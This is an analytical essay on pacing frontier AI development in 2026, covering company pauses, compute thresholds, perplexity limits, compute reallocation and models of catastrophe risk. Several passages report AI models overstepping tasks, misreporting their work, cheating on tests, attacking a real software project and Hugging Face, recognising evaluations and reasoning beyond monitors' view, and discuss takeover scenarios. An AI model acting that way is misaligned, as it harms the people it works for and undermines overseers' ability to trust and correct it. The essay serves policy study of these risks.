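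Even if another company would take the risk anyway, that may not excuse the company that takes it. Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps explain the companies' behaviour. He compares this reasoning, combined with market incentives, to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, and a more zealous man will take it if he refuses. Williams thought George could be right to refuse, even though refusing would make the weapons more likely. Someone who judges acts only by their results will think George should take the job.

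Anthropic has some evidence that it behaves better than its competitors. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. It also held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

Its models have also misbehaved. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British government test, and an OpenAI model scored best in Gray Swan's tests of cheating. Those tests show large differences between companies, so some developers would plausibly be much worse than others. The tests don't show that the company most convinced that it is careful is the safest.

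The industry's history is another reason for doubt. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new group had a reason to think it would be more careful than the one before, and the result was four companies in the race.

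Amodei hopes Anthropic's safety practices will lead other companies to improve theirs, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI soon followed with a similar commitment. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

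Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped to pass safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. However, while the New York bill was awaiting a decision, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly complained that its definitions were too broad. It is hard to know whether the laws would have passed without the company, but lawmakers probably found it useful that a leading developer said it could accept them.

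Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that the acceleration could be large. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, and because it could set an example from second place. Amodei replies that it would have less influence from second place.

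No one has measured either the improvement in rivals' conduct or the acceleration well enough to compare them. The defence may be right, but people outside the company have no good way to check it.

A developer that builds only because others will would have no reason to continue under a halt that reliably bound everyone, so its view of such a halt shows how much it relies on this defence. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, but he also cites the technology's benefits and his belief that it can be made safe. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party, and suspects that Amodei would still oppose one. If so, the real justification is the benefits, and people are entitled to a say in whether those are worth the danger. Amodei adds that if Anthropic came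 to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find that out in time.

### What the companies held back in 2026

A company's actions when restraint is expensive are better evidence of how it will behave than its promises are. In 2026, both leading developers held something back.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
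|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | The attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that Astra had critical hacking ability |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents that came to light in late July |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its tasks and misreported its work |
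| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no particular incident |

OpenAI wrote in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It said that securing its research systems had been very costly and had caused delays, and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. The pause was partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some training that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing",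 not ad hoc decisions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then argued for slowing the whole field. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported his proposal.

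Two weeks later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". This probably put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI still planned to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning for later versions.

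Of the four decisions, Anthropic's November delay bears most directly on training compute, because it postponed the pre-training of a new frontier model. It was also the only one that did not follow an incident or a failed test. Anthropic is using the time to move staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and to train sensitive models on isolated computers that are harder to steal from. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, frontier training compute increases by about 20% in six weeks. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

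Outsiders can't easily confirm even this much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, among the business risks in a filing to investors. Tech Trenches takes that as a reason to believe something really was delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but adds that Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule.

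Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising about $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but investors clearly didn't treat it as a disaster.

Critics see this as a commercial strategy. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's safety work as part of a narrative that strengthens its market position. Earlier in 2026, when the company proposed a way to coordinate a global slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving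 itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

In a reply quoted by UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok says real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public. That is only partly reassuring, because a leak in October revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. A company's motive matters when it claims to be safer than its rivals, because it would profit from that belief whether or not it was true, but the motive doesn't determine whether its proposals are good.

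The delays make the claim of better conduct more credible than it was a year earlier, at least when these two companies are compared with developers that held nothing back. They also suggest that a leading developer can show some restraint without doing itself serious harm. But they did little to address consent, since the companies still decided when to stop and when to resume. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough and proposes binding federal rules. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied in their own statement that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by building it. They did not explain what role governments should have.

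### Could safety work make the final failure worse?

The developers' defence assumes that careful building reduces harm. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question this with the story of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first. A kind onlooker should refuse, because a fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

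Applied to AI, the argument is about safety failures, meaning events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the incidents of 2026 don't count. It has four premises. First, a safety failure is certain to happen sooner or later. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Third, safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. It follows from these premises that people should not make AI safer.

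Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of harm, and the harm grows by 20% a year as AI improves. If the chance of a first failure is 50% each year, the expected harm is 1.25 units. Safety measures that cut the yearly chance to 25% would double the expected harm to 2.5 units.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but most people will reject its conclusion. They consider several ways out. One is to deny that failure is certain. If the yearly chance of failure started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of ever having a failure would be only about 19%. They doubt that safety can improve so fast, because it depends on fallible people and off switches, and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than damage. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse late on would be disastrous.

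These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain every year, and any constant yearly risk makes failure certain eventually. But that may take a long time. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the average wait is a thousand years. In the meantime, people would enjoy the benefits and could decide to stop increasing compute. The argument is based only on how bad the first failure would be, and leaves out the value of the time before it.

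A more serious weakness is that the first failure need not be the last, because AI developers, unlike the climber with broken bones, carry on. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and then resumed. If the industry carries on after every small accident, withholding safety measures adds small disasters without preventing the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first attack will be the larger one on the town, yet you should obviously save it. They agree that such cases complicate their argument, but answer that small accidents might prompt people to prevent larger ones, and that AI which seems safe may attract more money and so bring the final disaster sooner.

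The first answer is partly right, since the milder incidents of 2026 did lead to pauses and tighter security. But people could learn from them only because somebody noticed them. Monitoring often reveals a failure while a model is still weak, whereas chalk delays a climber's fall until the climber is higher up. The paper also allows measures that reduce the harm from a failure, such as antiviral drugs, provided that they don't encourage faster development.

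So the argument doesn't work against AI safety in general, but it does identify a danger in one use of it. A safeguard can add to the risk if it leads a developer to train a larger model than it otherwise would have, as chalk can lead a climber to go higher. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. If those safeguards work less well than the company believes, they will have helped it take a greater risk. Postponing a run, as Anthropic did in November, avoids the added risk for as long as the delay lasts.

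## Can limits on compute hold back dangerous capabilities?

A government could make every developer postpone its largest training runs by limiting the compute they may use. Compute is easier to measure than almost any other input to a model, so several laws on frontier AI already refer to it. But developers need less of it each year to reach a given capability, and the largest runs no longer always produce the most capable models. A fixed cap on the size of a run would therefore slow progress without stopping it. Limiting the compute that companies use for research would probably slow it more, but inspectors would have to see what each company does with its chips.

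### Why regulators count operations

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. Afterwards, an auditor can check the records and compare them with other companies'. Epoch AI calls these compelling advantages in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind.

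Large training runs also need equipment that is hard to hide. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100 chips a year, or 32,000 chips three months, if the chips work at 40% of full speed. With cooling, even the smaller cluster draws around 11 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so governments can start counting chips there.

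| Law | Threshold | What a model above it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework |
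| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws forbids a large training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order also required developers to report to the federal government at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Epoch AI suggests using compute thresholds to choose which models to scrutinize, without expecting them to predict exactly what a model can do. A threshold can serve that purpose even if it misclassifies some models. A cap on the size of training runs would need a closer link between compute and danger, because people would lose the benefits of every run it stopped and get no protection from the runs it allowed.

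### More capability from the same compute

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This surprised many outsiders. In early 2025, Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that the software developer Willison reproduced.

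So the American threshold doesn't cover many of the models it was presumably meant to cover. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which would match the EU's. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies because he thinks the company trains its models more efficiently.

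A regulator would have to keep lowering a compute cap to hold back a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP could, after two years, train a model as capable as one that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, about seven times the compute of the largest known run. To keep the same capability out of reach, the regulator would have to cut the cap to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A run at the two-year cap would need only about 220 H100s for a year, so it would be much easier to hide than a run at the original cap.

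The cap would still slow the growth of effective compute. If training compute would otherwise keep growing fivefold a year, and better methods added a sixfold gain, a developer's effective compute would grow 30-fold a year, or 4.9 doublings. Under the cap, only the sixfold gain would remain, or 2.6 doublings. The pace would fall by nearly half, provided that methods kept improving at the same rate and worked as well in smaller runs as in larger ones.

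Better methods may already be arriving faster. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

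METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives some reasons for caution. Other reasonable analyses of the scores put the speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and METR got only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

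Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that training compute has stopped mattering. METR was explaining why progress sped up, and training compute could have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much as before, while AI's help with research added the extra speed. But a regulator who watched only the size of training runs would not have noticed the acceleration.

### What a count of operations leaves out

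When European officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. More pre-training compute generally produced a more capable model. Later stages of training can now add a lot of capability with little compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with extra reinforcement learning that likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1 scored 77%, up from GPT-4o's 48%. Epoch AI thinks using the same extra compute for more pre-training would have changed the score very little. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to training compute.

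A developer can also transfer abilities from a large model to a small one through distillation, in which the small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that the large "teacher" gives to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the single token that actually came next, so the student learns faster. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. Regulators typically count only the student's training compute, although much of the student's ability comes from the compute used to train the teacher.

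How much distillation weakens a compute limit depends on which training runs the limit covers. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it private, and uses it to train a student with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which it releases. If a law counted only the compute used to train the released model, the student would fall below the American threshold. A cap on every training run would have prevented the company from producing the student this way, unless it had trained the teacher before the cap took effect or could use another company's model as the teacher.

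In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new AI laws relied on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pre-training runs, just as that approach seemed to be "hitting a wall". The warning about the laws was sound, but pre-training has since started to make progress again. OpenAI's models have improved steeply at prediction in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Developers can therefore make progress through pre-training or later stages, and a limit on one gives them a reason to invest more in the other.

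### Does finding better methods take compute?

Defenders of compute limits can reasonably reply that researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments, which take chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So a limit on research compute should slow algorithmic progress as well. But a cap on individual runs might speed it up, because a company could run more experiments on the chips it had meant for its largest run.

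*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett, who favours faster development), estimates how much compute went into developing past innovations. It covers 36 pre-training improvements used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible if no project could use more than eight H100 chips, or more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

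I think this somewhat understates what a cap could do. The study counts innovations without weighing how much each one helped, and the most valuable ones may be in the half that needed more compute. Among innovations that used a lot of compute, the amount required doubled each year, so a fixed cap would block more of them over time. Researchers also have to try ideas at scale to learn which ones work at scale. Still, the study is strong evidence against assuming that a cap on chips would stop new ideas.

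Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is more favourable to compute limits. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and training compute both grew at steady exponential rates. The paper argues that if progress in methods depends on spending on compute, the growth rate of time horizons should be proportional to that of compute. For example, if compute grew by 2.2× a year instead of 5×, time horizons that had been doubling every seven months would double about every 14 months.

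They applied this to OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute growth slows. AI that could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would then arrive seven years later than if the trend simply continued. But their model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research enough to replace growth in compute, and METR's findings suggest that something like this has started to happen at Anthropic.

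The two results are easier to reconcile if the relevant quantity is research compute. AI systems that do research run on chips, so as they take over more of the work, a company with fewer chips has fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, so it is still unclear how much Anthropic's progress depended on the chips running its AI assistants. A limit on research compute could therefore become more effective as AI does more research, even as a limit on single training runs becomes less effective.

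### Comparing four kinds of limit

| Proposal | What it restricts | What can still improve | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty cap on training runs | Operations in any one run | Methods, unless the treaty also covers research | Train in secret on a small cluster |
| Perplexity limit | How well a pre-trained model predicts text | Reinforcement learning, tools and methods not yet in use | Make the model look worse at prediction than it is |
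| Compute reallocation | Share of a company's compute spent on improving capabilities | Total compute, and ideas that need few chips | Relabel capabilities work as safety or product work |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | Work by people and older models | Improve in steps too small to count |

**Treaty caps on training runs.** The most restrictive proposals would cap training runs far below the size of today's largest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. Countries would have to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed for a year perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, so a run near the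 cap would usually need a monitored cluster.

If methods kept improving sixfold a year, though, a run at that cap would match GPT-4 after 20 months and a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP after about two and a half years. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods. This restriction would be much harder to enforce than the cap, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect a new training method shared by email.

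Plan A, another proposal for an international agreement, would instead make new methods public. Its designers reasoned that this would be safe because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether Anthropic's disclosure has undermined that reasoning, since smaller clusters than expected can train frontier models. One commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier and a pause could not last as long.

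Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's claim covered only most of its models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods could produce an equally capable model with a third of that. If so, a secret project would still need thousands of chips. These are an outsider's guesses. The treaty's designers need to know how much compute it takes to reach the first seriously dangerous ability with the best methods available, but companies treat that information as a trade secret.

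**A limit on prediction error.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers should limit what pre-training achieves, however much compute it takes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and its logarithm is the loss that scaling laws describe. A limit on perplexity would automatically allow less compute as methods improved, because a more efficient run would reach the limit sooner. This solves the main problem with a fixed cap on FLOP, which allows more capable models as methods improve.

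In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues for a limit on how low a model's loss can go, because unexpected abilities have appeared as loss has fallen. On the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not go past it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

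Kaplan replied that loss is a poor basis for a limit because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model while barely changing its loss. Some of the best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own models. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
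|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pre-training loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's pre-training loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow the company until late 2025. It would matter more now, because OpenAI's loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3.

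Pachocki and Kaplan also differ over which stage of training is more dangerous. Kaplan worries that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Kaplan acknowledges that larger models also recognise more often when they are being tested, so some of this improvement may not be real. He also accepts that stronger pre-trained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which supports Pachocki's view that stronger pre-training makes models harder to monitor. Neither has evidence that settles which danger is greater.

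A developer could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, so its perplexity is infinite. More subtly, a developer could train a model to put half of its probability on a meaningless token. This would raise its loss by 0.69, enough to make OpenAI's best model at mathematics look weaker than GPT-3.5, and the developer could restore its performance by ignoring that token. Auditors with access to the training code would catch crude tricks like these. They would find it harder to judge a company that changed its tokens or its training objective and said it had good technical reasons.

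Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a flawed standard could be improved and would be better than none. They doubt that a limit on pre-training would last by itself, since today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Companies could also keep discovering better pre-training methods without using them, which would allow rapid progress once the limit ended. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. The combination would be harder to cheat than any single measure, though companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures disagreed.

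In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose letting companies keep their chips but use fewer of them to make AI more capable. A company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. A cap on compute for improving capabilities would then move much of that 64% to the other uses.

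Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share of a company's compute used for capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, capabilities compute will return to its old level after about 13 months and then keep growing as fast as before. The cap therefore causes a single delay, and a longer slowdown would require lowering the share repeatedly or limiting total compute. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable system.

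Compared with a cap on single runs, this plan covers far more of what makes models better, including experiments, data generation and the AI assistants that help with research. It also lets companies earn money from their chips. But auditors must decide what each job is for. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work, but it would also produce a better product.

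In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that companies can't escape by rewording their plans. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research. They also mostly ignore activities that take very little compute. That makes auditing manageable, but Peter Barnett's study suggests that audits would miss some important ideas, since many past innovations took few chips to develop. Companies would still need compute to combine those ideas and train a frontier model with them, and the cap would limit how much they could use.

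Dario Amodei's November plan for Congress would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. The plan does not depend on a compute threshold. According to thezvi, Amodei presents its five elements as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption of state laws.

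The wait targets the process METR found, in which each model speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR estimated that overall progress had only doubled, which suggests that such reports greatly overstate the effect on progress. Still, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could leave its researchers about two models behind. They would keep working with the older models, so the wait would slow the acceleration more than the research itself.

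The law's effect would depend on how it defined "much stronger". If it compared each model only with the one before, a developer could train a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this. The developer and the regulator would still have to agree on how to measure strength, and the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan shows how hard that is.

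Anthropic has begun by voluntarily waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside the companies could check those decisions, but only if they can see what employees use the new model for as well as its test scores.

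## Would slowing down make catastrophe less likely?

A wait between AI models, or any other limit that works, gives people extra time. That lowers the risk of catastrophe only if they use the time to make AI safer, because existing AI may stay dangerous in the meantime. In recent economic models, a slowdown greatly reduces the risk if safety research makes steady progress, but can increase it if the research achieves little. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closer to reality. Most of the usual objections are reasons to design a slowdown carefully, though the objection about China also limits how long it could last.

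### Risk from waiting and risk from advancing

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two ways that danger can build up. State risk grows with the time spent at a given level of capability. For example, a model may escape or help someone make a weapon in any month it is in use. Step risk comes with each advance, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody has seen yet. It depends on how far developers go, however long they take.

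Suppose that all the risk is state risk, and that developers take 18 months to pass through a dangerous range of capability. At a hazard of 4% a month, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.96^18, or 52%. If they take 36 months instead, the chance is 77% at the same hazard, 52% at 2% a month, and 30% at 1%. Doubling the time therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the monthly hazard falls by more than half.

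Step risk, which comes with each new model, makes the case for slowing down easier. If crossing the same range takes five new models, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 41% at any speed, and any safety progress between models reduces it. If state and step risk each make up half of the total risk at full speed, doubling the time lowers the total when safety work cuts both by more than a third.

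A complete pause stops step risk while it lasts. State risk continues unless people also stop using the models they already have.

### How much safety could a year buy?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, put numbers on this trade-off for a single AI company. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Gans who modelled AI adoption.) The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. The company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and the hazard at any time is:

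(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces every later hazard in the same proportion.

Gan's main inputs are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which published *How to pace the US frontier*. In that example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which a strict safety regime would reduce to 40%. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve that reduction. If safety research gets 5% of the company's compute, a month of it must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that state and step risk are equal at full speed, and that hazard rises so steeply with capability that three quarters of it comes in the last three months.

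In the safest policy Gan examines in detail, the company spends the first year using all its compute for safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

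A company can also do more safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, describes a case in which the extra compute comes from customers and capability research stays on schedule.

| Policy in Gan's scenario | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None |
| More safety research, no delay | 51% | 11.5% of services during the 18 months |
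| 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% of services over five years |
| A year of safety research first, then all spare compute for safety | 2%, or 8% if research is 69% as productive | 13% of services over five years |

At the cost shown in the second row, the best rule that also slowed capability research lowered the risk of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. A government that wanted only this much safety could therefore leave the pace of development alone. Reaching the much lower figures in the last two rows requires both a delay and far more safety research.

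These figures support a slowdown less strongly than they appear to, because Gan built the benefit into the model by assuming that a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan describes the numbers as implications of the AI Futures Project's judgements, not as estimates. The benefit also depends on the starting risk. If all the hazards were lower, so that full speed carried a 5% risk, the policy that leaves an 8% risk in these figures would leave about 0.3%. Customers would give up just as much, but the risk would fall by less than five percentage points instead of 67.

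Gan also asks whether a regulator could cap the hazard at 4.9% a month for three companies combined while guaranteeing a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months if the company used all its compute for safety research. The total would be about 17 months, within the 30 the schedule allows. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits. Even meeting the cap could leave a high risk, since a hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe.

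If safety research achieved nothing, some limits would make catastrophe more likely. Reserving large shares of compute for customers and safety research would raise the chance by about 5 percentage points, and making the company do its research with models 21 months old would raise it by about 17. In both cases, the company would spend longer with dangerous models and learn nothing from the delay.

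### Why faster development could be safer

If technology itself eventually brings safety, people should get through the dangerous period quickly. In the example with a hazard of 4% a month, taking nine months instead of 18 would cut the chance of catastrophe from 52% to 31%.

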